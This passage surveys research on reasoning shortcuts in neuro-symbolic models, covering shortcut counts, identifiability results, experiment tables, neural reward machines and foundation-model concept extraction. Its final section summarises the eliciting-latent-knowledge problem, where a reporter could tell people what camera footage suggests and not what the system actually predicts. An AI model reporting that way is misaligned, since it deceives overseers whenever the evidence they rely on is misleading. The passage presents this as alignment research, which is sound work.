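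Bortolotti and colleagues estimated the number of shortcuts in the odd-or-even task when the data include every pair of digits and the network reads each digit separately. With four possible digits, they found 63 ordinary shortcuts and about 111,000 joint ones, or about 127 joint ones if unused cells are ignored. They give the range of digits as 0 to 4, but the counts match the four digits from 0 to 3. With eight possible digits, they found about 262,000 ordinary shortcuts and about 4.2 million joint ones, again ignoring unused cells.

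Learned rules weaken the constraints that labels place on the concepts. With fixed rules, the label "stop" restricts the extractor's output to one of seven particular combinations. If the rules are learned as an unrestricted table, the label requires only that the image not share an output with any "go" image. If a reconstruction term already keeps all eight combinations apart, the labels add no further information about the concepts, because some table fits the labels under any of the 8! = 40,320 ways to name the combinations.

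### When labels still suffice

Bortolotti and colleagues also extended the earlier positive result from fixed rules to learned rules, again assuming extrapolability, determinism and extremality. Under these assumptions, they proved that if no deterministic joint shortcut exists, every model with the best possible training score has the intended meaning, so the concepts and rules are both identifiable up to renaming.

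Digit addition with a shared per-object network meets the condition. If the network gave a 3 and a 5 the same name, the rules would receive the same input for a pair of 3s as for a pair of 5s, and could not output 6 for one and 10 for the other. The network must therefore give all ten digits different names. The labels then determine the whole addition table, so all 10! possible namings have the intended meaning.

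The theorem also assumes that the learned concepts can take the same set of values as the true ones, so the result depends on how a researcher describes the task. In the odd-or-even task, an extractor that reports only parity has merged concepts if the true concepts are the ten digits, but it is perfect if they are "odd" and "even". Bortolotti and colleagues accept that several vocabularies can be valid for one task and note that a coarser one may reduce the number of shortcuts. Fixed rules determine the vocabulary, but when the rules are learned, a person has to choose it, and merging concepts is a fault only if someone needs the finer distinctions.

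### What trained models learned

Bortolotti and colleagues tested five designs that learn their own rules, along with DeepProbLog, which received the correct rules. Every model processed the digits separately and trained on labels alone, with five runs per design. Before scoring the concepts, they found the best-fitting match between the learned names and the true ones, so harmless renaming did not lower the score. The rule score is how often the learned rules give the right label when applied to the true digits under the matched names.

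On addition, where no joint shortcut exists, the five designs had concept F1 scores of 0.80 to 0.99 and rule scores of 0.67 to 1.00. The results were very different on the odd-or-even task, where the training data included all 100 pairs.

| Model | Label F1 | Concept F1 | Collapse | Rule F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog (correct rules given) | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.36 | – |
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
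| Deep Symbolic Learning | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning, probabilistic version | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| The probabilistic version in a BEARS ensemble | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Self-explainable neural network | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.53 |

A collapse of 0.80 means a model used only two of the ten digit names. Both versions of Deep Symbolic Learning did this in almost every run, which suggests that they learned one name for odd digits and one for even digits. Of the about 834 million maps from digits to names that fit the labels under some rule table, only 90 use just two names. Training is therefore strongly biased toward merging digits under the same name, as it was with fixed rules on MNIST-EvenOdd.

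The rule scores are less informative because a model that uses two names trains only 4 of the 100 cells in its table, and the score depends mostly on the other 96. Random entries in those cells would give a score near 0.5, so such a score does not show that the rules mishandle the concepts they receive.

A second test used three-dimensional scenes of two to four objects, in which the label depends on conditions such as the presence of a large cube and a large cylinder. Label F1 was 0.99 for every model tested, but concept F1 was between 0.19 and 0.25, even for DeepProbLog with the correct rules. On the real driving scenes of BDD-OIA, a concept bottleneck model scored 0.62 for labels and 0.43 for concepts, but it got too many labels wrong to count strictly as a joint shortcut.

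### Good concepts with wrong rules

Bortolotti and colleagues tested the effect of annotations by training a concept bottleneck model on the odd-or-even data with the missing pairs. They supplied concept annotations, rule examples, both or neither. A rule example pairs the true digits, fed directly into the inference layer, with the correct label.

| Concept annotations | Rule examples | Label F1, familiar pairs | Label F1, missing pairs |
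|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| None | All | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| All | None | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| All | All | 0.97 | 0.97 |

A score of 0.01 is far worse than guessing, so the models had learned to give consistently wrong answers for the missing pairs, as the subtraction shortcut would predict. Full concept annotations raised the score only to 0.40, because they train the extractor to read the digits but do not determine what the rules should output for an even digit followed by an odd one.

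Only combining both kinds of supervision worked. Even then, the learned rules scored 0.69 on the missing pairs when they received the true digits, with large differences between runs. That is hard to reconcile with the labels' score of 0.97 on the same pairs. One possible explanation is that the layer normally receives a probability for every digit and uses more than the highest one.

The same failure would be dangerous in a self-driving car. Suppose every pedestrian in a driving dataset crosses in front of a red light, and annotations have taught the extractor to recognise both. If the rules are given, the car would still stop for a pedestrian at a green light. Learned rules could ignore pedestrians, because the red light is enough to predict every stop in the data, and the car would then drive on despite recognising the person correctly. Gaps in the data are therefore a greater threat to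 models that learn their rules, because correct concepts no longer guarantee correct decisions.

Entropy maximisation and reconstruction improved neither the concepts nor the rules of the concept bottleneck model on the odd-or-even task, and contrastive learning reduced merging without making the concepts more accurate. Restricting the rules may be more promising. According to Bortolotti and colleagues, Goyal and colleagues (2025) proved that a bottleneck model trained with a penalty favouring sparse connections can recover the intended concepts from labels.

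### Swapped items in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards instead of labels. Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024), in *Neural Reward Machines*, studied tasks in which the reward depends on what the agent has done so far. A reward machine is an automaton that tracks the agent's progress and sets the reward. Their version adds a network that must recognise the item at the agent's current position. The developer supplies the automaton, which corresponds to the rules, and the network learns to recognise the items, which are the concepts, only from the rewards.

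In one task, the agent moves around a grid containing a pickaxe, a lava cell, a door, a gem and empty cells, and must visit the first three in any order. The network can permute the labels of these three targets in 3! = 6 ways without changing any reward. It can also label the gem and the empty cells each as either "gem" or "empty", because neither affects progress. This gives 6 × 2² = 24 maps with the same rewards, out of 5^5 = 3,125 possible maps.

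Umili and colleagues call a shortcut "unremovable" if it survives every sequence of observations. Their algorithm tests each map on longer and longer sequences and discards it at the first wrong reward. It skips extensions that cannot change the outcome, such as those after the task has ended, and took less than a second on average, compared with about seven minutes for a brute-force search. Counting the correct map, an average of 27 maps survived in the simpler tasks and 6 in tasks that also included items to avoid. Umili and colleagues call these numbers relatively low, but Marconato and colleagues call them extremely high in their survey. The surviving maps are a small share of the 3,125 maps, but one wrong map is enough to mislead someone who reuses the concepts.

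The agents earned almost as much reward as agents that received the true items from the start, and generally much more than agents with a recurrent network and no knowledge of the task. Marconato and colleagues explain that the shortcuts did no harm here because they only swapped items and never merged items that had to be told apart for the task.

Their survey illustrates the danger with a task in which the agent must reach both the pickaxe and the gem before the door. If the network has swapped the two items, the error has no effect until a new task requires the pickaxe first and the agent walks to the gem instead. This harm follows from the theory, but the experiments measured reward on the original tasks, so they don't show how often networks swapped items or how much harm a swap does later.

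*Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025) extends the method to agents that must also learn the automaton. According to Marconato and colleagues, this line of work uses detected shortcuts to simplify what the agent has learned. If the task never distinguishes two symbols, the method can merge them, which gives a smaller automaton that is easier to explain. Merging treats the ambiguity as redundancy, which is reasonable as long as nobody needs the distinction elsewhere.

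### Large pretrained models

A developer can now ask a large pretrained model which concepts an image contains, then apply a set of rules to its answer. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) compares this approach with conventional training on labels. The prompted models included Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, and the main trained system was Scallop, a neuro-symbolic framework similar to DeepProbLog. People wrote the programs that derived the answers from the concepts.

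The best trained system was more accurate than the best prompted model on three of the five tasks, by 11 to 31 percentage points, and less accurate on the other two, by 15 and 39 points. Stein and colleagues then examined cases in which Scallop was right and prompted Gemini was wrong. Scallop had found the true concepts in none of these cases on the family relationships task, 14% on the geometric scenes task, and 16% on the task of identifying plants from their leaves. In one family story, Scallop's output included an invented fact, that one man was another's son, and the program derived the right answer from it.

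They call this behaviour symbol hallucination. The term covers reasoning shortcuts and also programs with mistakes or gaps, which can reach the right answer only from wrong concepts. The sample contains only cases that the prompted model got wrong, so the low percentages are not general rates. The true concepts for the leaves were also uncertain. Most human judges disagreed with Scallop's output about the edge and shape of the leaf, but they hardly agreed with one another about its texture.

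The survey by Marconato and colleagues describes symbol hallucination as a failure of prompted language models. In these measurements, however, the hallucinating model was the one trained on labels. Prompted models also made mistakes, but nothing had rewarded them for mistakes that happened to produce the right label. The shortcut argument concerns what training on labels selects, so it does not apply to a model never trained on the task's labels. It applies again if a developer fine-tunes the model through the rules. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning could bring back the problems of training, though a capable starting model should lessen them.

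The idea that pretraining itself prevents shortcuts is still a conjecture. Marconato and colleagues expect pretraining to act like concept supervision and training on many tasks at once. A model that learns to match images to captions is trained on some captions that name a concept outright and others that depend on it in different ways. If the model confused pedestrians with red lights, it would match the wrong caption to a picture of someone crossing an empty road. Colours and shapes appear in so many captions that a model probably has to keep them apart. The conjecture is weaker for concepts that captions rarely mention or that nearly always appear together. No one can check it by counting maps, because captions do not come with a known set of rules.

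As of August 2026, Marconato and colleagues listed as open the question of whether large pretrained models suffer from reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense. They expect that the theory will need extending first, since these models have no separate concept extractor and inference layer. Several other studies from 2026 concern related failures:

- Some vision-language models write down image coordinates while they reason. *Where and Why is Grounded Reasoning Useful?* (2026) replaced the coordinates with random ones, and many open models did about as well as before on perception and spatial tasks. Their answers apparently did not depend on the coordinates, whereas in a reasoning shortcut the answer does depend on the wrongly learned concept.
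- *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) tested ten vision-language models on conflicts between an image and common expectations, such as a blue banana. The models registered the visual information even when they gave the expected answer, "yellow". This resembles correct concepts with wrong rules, except that the answer is wrong too.
- *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that the word "red" could trigger a learned movement in robot-control models wherever the red object was. New layouts exposed the error, so this is an ordinary shortcut that more varied data could correct.
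- *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) removed the images from its test questions to find out which scores models could reach by guessing common answers. That also detects ordinary shortcuts.

A strict test would need a task on which the model gets every label right, a reliable way to read its concepts from its internal activity, and evidence that its answers depend on those concepts.

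### Eliciting latent knowledge

In 2021, the Alignment Research Center posed a similar problem under the name "eliciting latent knowledge". Suppose an AI system guards a diamond and can predict what will happen to it. Developers train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", using cases that people can judge from camera footage. An honest reporter would answer from the system's own predictions, but another reporter could instead predict what a person would conclude from the footage. The two agree on every training answer and differ only when the footage is misleading. As with reasoning shortcuts, both solutions get a perfect score and more examples of the same kind cannot separate them, so something other than the training answers must favour the right one. With a reasoning shortcut, a person can supply the missing information by looking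 at the image and annotating the concept. The reporter's training is already closer to concept supervision, because it uses direct answers about the concept to be reported. Correct answers for cases with misleading footage would distinguish the two reporters, but people cannot supply them because they misjudge those cases.
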